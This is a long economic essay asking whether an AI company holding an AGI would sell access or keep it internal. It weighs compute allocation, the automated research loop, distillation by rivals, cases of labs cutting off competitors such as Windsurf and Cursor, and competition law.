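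In the first case, the researcher does a tenth of the original work on each project, and so can finish ten projects in the time that one used to take. An employee can become more valuable this way, because dismissing the researcher would now mean losing ten projects rather than one.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Nobody lost a job as a result, because nobody would have made the fixes without Claude.

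This works only while the company has more good projects than it can do. Anthropic says that it does, and that its staff now come up with far more ideas than it can pursue. If a company's staff could finish ten projects for every one it had, it would need only a tenth of them. The remaining staff would also lose their value to the company if AI learned to do the last 10 days' work, so their pay could rise for years and then fall very quickly.

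Some of the work in those last 10 days is already moving to AI. When Claude began producing more code than people could review, Anthropic began using an automated reviewer to check every proposed change. Anthropic calculates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Choosing what to do next has proved harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and had its models propose a next step instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

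### Whether hiring rules out an AGI

AI companies have grown quickly. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. In March 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not confirm the report, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which uses a job-board tracker, counted 749 open positions at OpenAI on 21 August. Alphabet doesn't publish a separate headcount for Google DeepMind.

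Sceptics sometimes point to the vacancies as proof that these companies have no AGI, and there is a good argument behind the remark. An AI company knows better than anyone what its models can do. It can start a new copy in minutes, whereas finding an engineer takes months, and the engineer may cost over a million dollars a year. If a copy could do the job for less, hiring the engineer would be a waste of money. Companies can exaggerate in a press release for free, but they have to pay the people they hire. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock also takes four years of service to earn, so the company seems to expect that people who join in 2026 will still be useful in 2030. (It could dismiss them sooner and cancel the stock they hadn't yet earned, so this last point is weaker than it looks.)

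One reply is that a company can replace most of the labour behind each sale and still hire, because the business is growing faster than AI can take over the work. Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, but its quarterly revenue rose 86-fold, so it needed about 93% fewer people per dollar of revenue. Anthropic credits Claude with part of the difference. It is hard to say how much, because any software company can serve many more customers without hiring in proportion, and Epoch AI points out that revenue per employee depends heavily on the industry.

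Selling AI also creates work for people. Many of OpenAI's planned hires were for sales and "technical ambassadorship", its term for helping businesses use its tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* links much of the hiring to a product that needs developers to work at the customer's site. A client may want to deal with a person even if an AI could give the same advice. But client preferences don't explain why OpenAI also planned to hire engineers and researchers.

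The other reply is that the AI does most of a job and the company needs people for the rest. This explains well why AI companies were hiring in 2026, when AI wrote most of the code and people chose most of the experiments. It is a weaker defence of the view that one of these companies already had an AGI, because an AGI can do nearly all of a competent professional's mental work, including reviewing code and choosing experiments. If a company has to hire researchers because its AI has poor research judgement, it doesn't have an AGI.

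A company with a real AGI might still hire researchers if it were short of compute. In the earlier invented example, the first in-house copy was worth $2 million a year and later copies were worth steadily less. The 60,000th copy does work worth $1.4 million and the 70,000th $1.3 million, which is about what Anthropic's average employee costs. If the company can run only 60,000 copies, it has 10,000 more jobs worth at least $1.3 million each and no copies to do them. It should hire people for those jobs, even though a copy could do any of them equally well.

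A job opening would therefore be most informative if the company had compute to spare and its AI supposedly did that work well and cheaply. Anthropic's openings in 2026 were less informative because the company had too little compute even for its paying customers.

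## Spending computing power on the next model instead of on customers

For most in-house work, a company can use only so many copies of an AGI. Once it has enough accountants, for example, it may as well sell the remaining copies. AI research may be an exception, and this is the best economic case for keeping an AGI. The research produces a better AI, which can do more valuable research than the one before. A company that always has good research for another copy to do would sell none, like the company in the earlier example that had in-house work for all 1,000,000 copies.

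### The research loop

AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive people an AI company employs, so the company has the most to gain from using AI to add to their number. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that goes from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They expect the revenue from selling access to look small beside what such a company could achieve. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) roughly estimated that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries.

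The company has copies of its AI work on the next model. They think of training methods, write the software and run experiments, and the company uses what they find to train a better model. It then replaces the old copies with copies of the better one, which do the same research faster or do research that the old ones couldn't, and the process starts again.

Whether each round is shorter than the last depends on two numbers. Suppose that each new model makes research *g* times as fast, while each improvement takes *d* times as much work as the one before, because the company has already used the easy ideas. Each round then takes *d*/*g* times as long as the previous one. If the first takes 12 months, *g* is 2 and *d* is 1.5, the next two take 9 months and 6.75, and all the rounds together, however many there are, fit into four years. If *d* is 2.5 instead, the next two take 15 months and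 nearly 19, and progress slows down even though every model doubles the speed of research. (No real company could fit endless rounds into four years, since experiments and training runs take time on real chips.)

In January 2025 the essayist Gwern Branwen described a version of the loop in which the AI doesn't need to have any research ideas. He was writing about o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. When o1 solves a hard problem after many false starts, OpenAI can remove the false starts and train the next model on the clean solution. The next model finds such solutions more directly and can move on to harder problems. In Gwern's view, much of the purpose of a strong model is to make training data for its successor. He was mildly surprised that OpenAI had sold o1-pro, a version that used more compute on each answer, instead of keeping it private and using the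 compute to train o3.

OpenAI could sell an answer, which would help one customer once, or use it to train the next model, which could improve everything that model did. OpenAI couldn't easily do both with the same answer, because by default it didn't train on business customers' sessions.

The method works only if the company can tell which answers are right. That is easy for a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass a test, but much harder for a legal opinion. Gwern's argument is also mostly about when to sell. He expected each round to make a given level of ability much cheaper to run, so a company that waited could serve a better model at a fraction of the cost. That is a good reason not to sell the expensive models in between, but it doesn't justify holding back the cheap one that comes after them.

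### Dividing the compute

The earlier rule for how many copies to keep also applies to compute, with research as the in-house use. Let *x* be the share of its compute that it uses for research, *R*(*x*) what that research will eventually earn in today's money, and *S*(1 − *x*) the profit from using the rest to serve customers. If the company uses some compute for each, the total is greatest where

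*R*′(*x*) = *S*′(1 − *x*),

which means that the last unit of compute earns as much in research as it would in sales. If each unit of sales also does harm *h* by strengthening rivals, the right-hand side becomes *S*′(1 − *x*) − *h*.

The company sells nothing only if even the last unit of compute is worth more in research than in sales, or *R*′(1) > *S*′(0) − *h*. This condition is hard to satisfy, because a company can sell its first units of compute to the customers who will pay most. A company short of compute would normally raise its prices and keep those customers long before it stopped selling altogether.

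Extra research compute probably also becomes less valuable as the company adds more. Ten million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run. Compute came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues.

Besides, much of *R* may itself come from sales. Research earns money when a company uses or sells its results, and AI companies have so far mostly sold them. In that case, a high value for research is a reason to sell less this year in order to sell more next year. It is a reason to withhold an AGI only if the company has a better use for the next model than selling it.

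### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic has published enough to show roughly how it divides its compute. Compute is its largest cost, accounting for $7.33 billion of the $12.65 billion it spent on operations in 2025, according to the Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates how the spending is divided.

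| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Paying customers therefore got at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Anthropic could have sold more, because customers wanted more compute than it had.

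These figures allow a rough estimate of how much Anthropic gave up by not serving more customers. It took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving costs. Partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, which leaves about $5.50. With demand unmet at existing prices, another dollar spent on serving might have brought in a similar amount. Anthropic instead spent that dollar on training, research or its own use of Claude. If it chose well, it expected the last dollar spent on those uses to be worth about $5.50 too.

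Someone who believes in the loop would expect a company to value research this highly. But a company that sells every model it trains would also use a lot of compute on training, because its customers would leave once a rival had a better model. The figures on where the compute went therefore don't show whether Anthropic meant to sell the resulting models.

The figures also don't separate training and research from internal use. The $5.93 billion covers both the training of new models and Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff, some of which may have had nothing to do with research. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Part of the spending may also have been unplanned, since Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead and demand grew enormously in that time. But Anthropic describes all its compute as one shared resource, so it could still have moved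 chips from research to customers.

Although the share going to paying customers fell, Anthropic spent 2.3 times as much on serving them as it had a year earlier. In September 2026 it released Opus 5.5, which it said cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because the price was lower and the model was more efficient. A company that wanted to save its compute for research would be more likely to raise its price.

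OpenAI seems to have moved in the opposite direction. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The two companies were in the same business and both racing towards AGI, but they changed the split in different directions, so the loop can't have been the only cause.

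### What a company would gain by stopping sales

Gan models how fast an AI company's research advances. The pace of progress is

φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε,

where *K* is the company's total compute, *x* is again the share it uses for research, and *F* is how capable its best model is. The loop is in φ(*F*), which rises with *F* because a better model does research faster. The exponent ε measures how much the pace depends on compute. Gan's main scenario starts with an AI that automates coding and ends 18 months later with one that outperforms top human experts. Over that period φ rises tenfold and compute doubles every six months. With ε at ½, halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was. Gan assumed some of these numbers and took others from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't estimates of how AI research really behaves.

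In this scenario, a company that cuts the share of its computing power spent on research from 50% to 25% finishes 4.1 months later than it otherwise would. If its total computing power didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the time a company would save by stopping sales. Suppose Anthropic had moved the 27% of its compute that served paying customers to research, and that the other 73% was already all used for research. Research would go 1.17 times as fast (√(100/73)), which would shorten the 18 months by about 1.7 months. A company that used only half its compute for research would save more, about 3.6 months.

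An AGI might make compute more valuable to research than Gan assumes. While people do the research, doubling the chips doesn't double the pace, because the same people have to think of ways to use them. With an AGI, compute can run researchers as well as experiments, so the pace might rise almost in proportion to compute (ε close to 1). Even then, Anthropic would save only about 2.3 months by taking compute from customers. That would give research 37% more compute, but a company whose compute doubles every six months can get the same increase by waiting less than three months.

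Anthropic would have given up $16.3 billion of revenue every six months for this gain. It had about $131 billion on hand in mid-2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could have managed without that revenue for a while. The gain is small because research already had most of the compute. The larger the share of compute a company already uses for research, the less it can add by refusing customers.

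Gan built the model to study whether a regulator that wants an AI company to do more safety research should take the compute from customers or from research into stronger models. At the regulator's best allocation, when nothing else constrains it, the last unit of compute is equally valuable in capability research, safety research and serving customers. This resembles the rule for a company, but value here includes a lower risk of catastrophe, and the AI company in the model has no aims of its own. The model therefore can't predict whether a company would withhold an AGI.

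Taking compute from capability research means customers get better models later. The delay is smaller when research has a larger share of the compute. Each percentage point taken from research delays them by 0.11 months if research has 50% of the compute, but by only 0.09 months if it has 65%. In Gan's main scenario, once research has more than about 64%, compute for safety should come from research before it comes from customers, however much compute customers could use. From Anthropic's accounts, Gan infers that at least 73% of its compute went to uses other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, and at least 62% in 2025. By the 2026 figure, Anthropic should slow its capability research to free compute for safety.

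Gan accepts that this 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could easily be below 64%. Subtracting the highest estimate for free use leaves 66%. Gan also reports that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. Subtracting that too leaves about 62%, and any internal use that wasn't research would lower the figure further.

The end of Gan's model matters more to a company deciding whether to sell an AGI. In the main case, customers' share of compute jumps from 45% to 95% once the company finishes its capability research, which no longer needs the chips. Gan assumes this jump, and also considers a case in which customers can't use the extra compute. But if research does eventually have nothing valuable left to find, the loop would delay sales of AI labour and then greatly increase them.

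### What AI researchers expected

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about what companies would do with an AI that could significantly speed up AI research. They had invited 182. They found seven participants by searching for papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and earlier participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

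Field read the transcripts and listed the reasons people gave. The team had Claude classify what each participant expected, one transcript at a time, with an option for those who had expressed no position. Nobody measured how closely a second reader would have agreed with Field's list.

Of the twenty participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such an AI for internal use, four expected a public release, and six gave more qualified answers, for example that it would depend on the company.

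| Reason | In favour of | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| A release would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Compute is limited | Internal use | 10 |
| Others might copy or misuse the AI | Internal use | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
| Governments might intervene | Release | 7 |
| Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | Release | 6 |
| Outside customers have uses that the company lacks | Release | 4 |
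| Secrets would get out anyway | Release | 3 |

These counts don't add up to the number of people on each side, because one person could give reasons for both. The compute argument and the need for money came up equally often. A start-up founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, since AI companies have to show investors growing revenue. A researcher at a frontier company saw "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because AI companies know so little about fields other than AI.

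The abstract gives a higher figure than ten, reporting that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities increasingly for internal use. Field and colleagues don't explain how they got this number, and adding all six qualified answers to the ten gives only 16. The 17 probably reflects a looser question. Someone could expect companies to hold back more than they do now but still release most of what they build, and the abstract also counts use by governments. Ten is the safer figure to quote. It is half of those who gave a clear answer and 40% of everyone interviewed.

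Even the ten may overstate what AI researchers in general believed. Only about one in seven of those invited took part. People who had written about automated AI research, or whose friends had recommended them for an interview about it, were also probably more likely than most to take the loop seriously.

The interviewers defined the AI in question as one able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Taken literally, that definition makes the ten's prediction wrong about Anthropic. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of the research and development work that Anthropic measured, and Anthropic was selling versions of Claude to anyone who would pay. But many of the ten may have been thinking of a much stronger AI. The interviewers had kept the definition broad so that people could describe whatever they had in mind.

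### How strong the loop is

Finishing two months early could be worth a great deal if progress is speeding up, though little if it is steady. By the end of Gan's scenario, research on the same compute goes ten times as fast as at the start, so a two-month lead at that point equals 20 months of work at the original pace. If the leading company's advantage in ability keeps growing, rivals may never get another chance to compete.

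Stix and colleagues have this in mind when they describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead is best able to pull further ahead. They cite the International AI Safety Report for the phrase, but the passage they quote is about a model that costs a lot to train and very little to run, so the leader can serve a huge market cheaply. A company gets that advantage by selling its AI, so the passage doesn't support the idea that the leader would stop selling.

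They also looked for signs that companies were already keeping models to themselves, such as the six months OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it. OpenAI said it used the time for safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model. The delay shows that a company can have a much better model than the public knows about, but not that OpenAI kept GPT-4 back to speed up its research.

The measured effect of AI on research was still modest in August 2026, when Anthropic didn't yet believe its research was going twice as fast. Suppose the true speedup was 1.8 and three generations of Claude had contributed equally. Each would then have made research about 1.22 times as fast. Leaving aside the growth in compute, the rounds would get shorter only if each improvement took less than 1.22 times as much work as the last. If most of the gain came from the newest model instead, the loop was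 getting stronger.

Anthropic's plans assume that AI will automate AI research. thezvi describes "closing the loop" as the company's core business plan and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Field and colleagues found that most researchers at frontier companies also saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more of the progress at first hand, but some of the sceptics pointed out that their employers have a reason to exaggerate it to investors.

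Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. This matches Anthropic's experience in 2026, when its models wrote most of the code but rarely improved on a good researcher's choice of what to do next.

Believers in the loop can reasonably reply that a speedup measured before AGI may be a poor guide to the speedup afterwards. Amdahl's law limits the speedup only while people still do part of the work, and an AGI can by definition do nearly all of it. A shortage of compute would still limit experiments, and nobody yet knows how far better ideas can make up for it.

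But a company can run the loop and sell the AI at the same time. In Gan's formula, with ε at ½, making research 1.5 times as fast is worth as much as having 2.25 times the research compute, and Anthropic would get that benefit from Claude whether or not anyone else could rent it. Refusing to sell would add only the customers' share of the compute, which in the example was worth about two months. It would also stop rivals from using the same AI to speed up their own research, which could easily be worth more than the compute. Stopping rivals was also the most common reason given in the interviews for keeping an AI internal.

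## Keeping the AI from rivals

A company that sells access to its AI may sell to customers who use it to compete with the company. Another AI developer can use the model in its own research, or distil it by training its own model on the answers. A software firm can use the model to build a product that competes with the seller's. These are good reasons to refuse some customers, but most customers do none of these things.

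In the earlier example of a company that could run a million copies of its AGI, an average harm of $120,000 per sale stopped sales altogether. If 1% of the buyers caused all of that harm, each sale to one of them would cost the company $12 million. A company that could tell the buyers apart would refuse the 1% and sell to everyone else.

### Rival labs as users

A company that sells its model loses part of its lead when a rival lab uses the model for research, but the loss is serious mainly when the seller is far ahead. Suppose the rival would need 12 months to match the model without AI help, and the model makes research 1.5 times as fast. Renting it would cut the 12 months to 8. But a rival lab normally has its own model. If that model already makes the rival's research 1.4 times as fast, the rival would catch up in about 8.6 months anyway, and renting would save it less than three weeks.

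Raising the price would hardly deter a rival lab that expects to earn billions from its next model. The seller can forbid customers by contract from using its AI to develop a rival. Anthropic's terms, for example, bar customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models. Such a term is hard to enforce because a programmer at an AI lab asks for much the same help as a programmer at a bank. Checking who owns an account catches a lab that signs up under its own name, but not an employee with a personal subscription.

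Anthropic enforced the term against OpenAI in the summer of 2025 by blocking its access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that this became public on 1 August, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* adds that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools. OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and said it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. The American Bazaar reports that Anthropic would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so even Anthropic's largest competitor lost only its everyday use of Claude.

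### Distillation

A rival that distils a model avoids much of the cost of finding out how to get good answers, so it can charge less than the company that paid for the research. It still needs a decent model of its own to start from and the chips to train it. Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because the rival can copy only what the seller has already released.

The practice extends beyond China. Benzinga (2026) reports, citing OpenAI, that Elon Musk testified in a federal trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train its chatbot Grok.

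But the labs' loudest complaints are about Chinese developers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever the company operates. It cited national security and said such companies could use distillation to compete with American ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

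These are Anthropic's own counts, and Anthropic also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, which the accusation helps to justify. If the counts are roughly right, they show why account checks are difficult. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer could easily reach, so a seller has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts belong together. Other sellers will have some of the evidence, since a distiller can buy from several of them. Bloomberg reported that by April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

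Higher prices are a poor defence here too. If each answer costs 10 cents, 16 million answers cost $1.6 million, which is very little compared with the billions a leading lab spends on research. To raise that to $160 million, the seller would have to charge honest customers a hundred times as much.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder for rivals to copy. Step-by-step reasoning is better training material than answers alone, because a rival's model can learn the steps. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full reasoning, and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals can still train on the final answers, however, and honest customers lose a way to check the model's work.

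### Customers that compete with the seller

A business that builds a competing product on the model takes sales from the seller's own product, but it also pays the seller for every request. If the seller would have made $30 a month from a programmer who chose another company's tool instead, and it makes $20 from that tool's use of the model, it loses $10 a month. In principle, the seller could recover that by charging more for the model. It can't so easily use price to protect itself from a customer that trains a replacement for the model while paying for access, or from one that a rival lab buys.

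Anthropic faced the second problem in June 2025 with Windsurf, a start-up whose programming tool ran partly on Claude. The press had reported that OpenAI was buying it for $3 billion. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for its Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice, as DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude* reports. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the reported takeover was the main reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". (OpenAI apparently still had API access of its own, which it lost less than two months later.)

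Kaplan also mentioned limited compute. The shortage was real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic cut off Windsurf in particular. Windsurf had offered to pay for full capacity, according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, but Anthropic preferred to keep that capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Windsurf soon found other providers for the Claude 3 models, though not for the new Claude 4. After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, another start-up, Cognition, bought the company, and Anthropic restored its access.

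OpenAI's dispute over Cursor followed a similar course on a larger scale. Cursor, a code editor, offered models from several labs. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, was buying Cursor to compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together. The $60 billion purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new models before then, including the forthcoming Astra.

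OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives a lack of trust as the reason for the withdrawal. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also had to decide quickly, because its contract allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after Cursor changed hands. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex and turn access to models into a competitive weapon.

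The terms of the notice fit both motives. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, and SpaceX's editor would still have displayed the answers, so the cutoff looks like an incomplete defence against distillation. But it would have made Cursor less convenient than Codex, and OpenAI would not have had to rely on SpaceX to follow a contract.

OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline came instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, would carry the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says that the agreement has stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that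 neither company disclosed the price.

SpaceX was as much a competitor in December as in August, and the only publicly known change was the contract. This suggests that a company can sometimes protect itself with better terms instead of refusing to supply a rival, although OpenAI hasn't explained what the protections are.

OpenAI may have had other reasons to settle. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its share sale, and that SpaceX may have hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it already did to Anthropic for a reported $1.25 billion a month. Nobody has confirmed these guesses, but SpaceX does supply its competitors. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) describes its compute deals with Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection. A lab that refuses to sell to SpaceX therefore has to consider whether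 it will need SpaceX's chips.

### A model of worse service

A seller can also keep supplying a competitor but give it worse service. It could answer the competitor's requests more slowly, limit their number, or save new features for its own product. Outsiders find this kind of foreclosure much harder to spot than a refusal to sell or a price rise.

In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) works out mathematically when keeping an AI from rivals is profitable. One company supplies an AI model to a number of identical app makers and also sells its own app. It sets the price of access and the quality of service, both for the app makers and for itself. The app makers then decide whether to enter the market, how much effort to put into their apps and what to charge, and consumers choose among all the apps. Bad service makes an app worse directly and also gives its maker less reason to put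 effort into it.

Suppose slowing its competitors would bring the company customers worth $15 million a year. If one app maker that pays $10 million a year switched to another supplier as a result, the company would still gain $5 million a year. If two such app makers switched, it would lose $5 million a year.

In Besanson's main result, the company gives its own app better service when

α*m* × *s*₁(1 − *s*₁ + *s*₂) > *p*ρη / *q*.

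The left side is what the company gains from winning customers. α is the share of an app's quality that depends on the AI service, *m* is the profit on each customer of the company's own app, *s*₁ is that app's market share, and *s*₂ is the market share of each competitor. The right side is the access revenue the company puts at risk. *p* is the price of access, ρ is the chance that an app maker enters the market, η is how strongly that chance depends on the service, and *q* is the quality of service the app makers get. The gap in quality is the left side minus the right, divided by a number for how fast the cost of service rises with its quality.

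The incentive weakens when access is expensive, when app makers readily leave, when the company earns little on its own app, or when the AI matters little to the app's quality. Software that lets an app switch between labs' models therefore protects the app's maker. The revenue figures Besanson collects suggest that Anthropic had more to lose than OpenAI from cutting off customers. Businesses and the API brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, while ChatGPT brought in about two-thirds of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic was the first of the two to cut off a large customer, so a company's revenue mix does not reliably predict what it will do.

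Besanson also estimates the size of the gap for real companies on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports about 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. These figures don't follow from the formula. With the values listed for Google, the left side of the formula can't exceed about 0.08 whatever its market share, even before subtracting the revenue at risk. The values listed for OpenAI can't produce its figure either. Besanson warns against treating the numbers as measurements, but they and the ranking of companies based on them don't work as illustrations either. The directions of the effects are more reliable, since they come from the trade-off itself.

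The formula probably overstates the incentive in one respect. It assumes that app makers pay a fixed fee, so the company loses money only if one of them stays away. Under real API pricing, the company also loses the fees from every customer who moves from a competitor's app to its own. Besanson also includes only one supplier, and acknowledges that real app makers can choose among at least three.

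In a two-period extension, the company treats app makers well until they have built their products around its model. It then lets the service decline until leaving would be barely worth the trouble. Customers who complain will find this hard to prove. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers reported that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some guessed that Anthropic had moved its compute to Mythos, a stronger model that it offered only to chosen partners. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that an ordinary shortage of capacity would look the same from outside.

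Another extension covers restricted releases such as Mythos, where a seller gives its best model only to partners. This puts everyone else's products at a disadvantage until the seller releases the model more widely. But Mythos' dozen or so partners included Google and Microsoft, which are odd choices if the aim was to weaken competitors.

### When refusing a few is not enough

In each case, the company refused particular rivals and kept selling to nearly everyone else. Two of the refusals ended within months, once the customer had a new owner or a new contract. We would expect this if a few buyers do most of the harm, and it weakens the claim that fear of rivals would stop a company from selling its AGI.

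Selective refusal works only if the seller can keep the model from the buyers it refuses. Windsurf got older Claude models from other providers, and the accounts Anthropic complained of were fraudulent. If a few thousand answers were enough for a rival, missing a single account would again leave the seller to choose between selling to everyone and selling to no one.

Refusing to sell to rivals also works only while the seller has few of them. Today an AI company competes mainly with other labs and with makers of programming tools. If it used an AGI to enter law, banking and medicine, it would also compete with its customers in those industries, and refusing its competitors would mean refusing almost everyone. Fear of rivals therefore gives a company more reason to withhold an AGI if it already plans to take over other industries than if it plans to sell AI labour.

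But if other labs sell an equally good model, refusing to sell to a rival mostly costs the company revenue, as it would if Amazon refused to sell cloud services to Netflix.

### What competition law allows

American law mostly leaves a company free to choose its customers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist has no general duty to help its competitors. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of a resort's four ski areas was held liable after it ended a profitable joint ticket with the fourth and refused to sell it lift tickets even at full price. European law can require a dominant company to supply a competitor, but under *Bronner* (1998) only if the input is indispensable, the refusal threatens to eliminate all competition from that competitor, and the company has no objective justification for refusing.

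None of the refusals so far comes close to meeting these tests. Besanson cites estimates that Anthropic had 32% of business use of AI models through APIs, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. Windsurf and Cursor could both turn to other labs.

A company that owned the only AGI would be in a different position, since competitors could not get a substitute. In the United States, it might still be legally safer if it had never sold the AGI. The court in *Trinko* distinguished *Aspen* partly because the ski company in *Aspen* had given up a profitable arrangement and had refused a competitor something it sold to the public. Agreements between labs are riskier than decisions each lab makes alone, because the law treats a joint refusal more severely. Labs can probably share signs of fraud more safely than a list of companies that none of them will serve.

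Some economists want stronger duties. Vipra and Korinek suggest that regulators may need to guarantee customers equal access to the most advanced models. Besanson proposes requiring large providers to give competitors the same quality of service as their own apps, and to publish their reasons whenever they give only some customers their best model. Read literally, the duty to publish reasons wouldn't apply to a company that withheld its best model from every customer.

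Ordinary competition cases would finish too late to matter much. Besanson estimates that they take five to ten years, by which time the model in dispute would be several generations old.

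## Why a company would sell: money, competition and contracts

An AI company that refuses to supply one competitor loses one customer. If it refused everyone, it would have to pay for its data centres without revenue from customers, and by late 2026 the leading companies had promised to pay for a great many data centres.

### How long $130 billion would last

Anthropic could do without customers more easily than most companies. By the middle of 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and, as thezvi points out, had spent very little of it. At the end of September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its share offering in November raised $81.3 billion, and about $79.4 billion of that should go to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,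 but has pared gains since* (2026) reports another $26 billion from a private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. With the proceeds of both sales added to its September balance, Anthropic had about $237 billion, less anything it had spent since September.

Anthropic had also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

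If Anthropic had stopped all sales on 1 October 2026, it would have about $167 billion left after the first year's payments. The other $378 billion due by the end of 2030 comes to $9.7 billion a month if spread evenly, so the money would run out after another 17 months, early in 2029. Without the share sale and the placement, it would run out in the spring of 2028. Wages and other costs would bring both dates forward, but some of the commitments depend on suppliers delivering the capacity, so late or missed deliveries could push the dates back.

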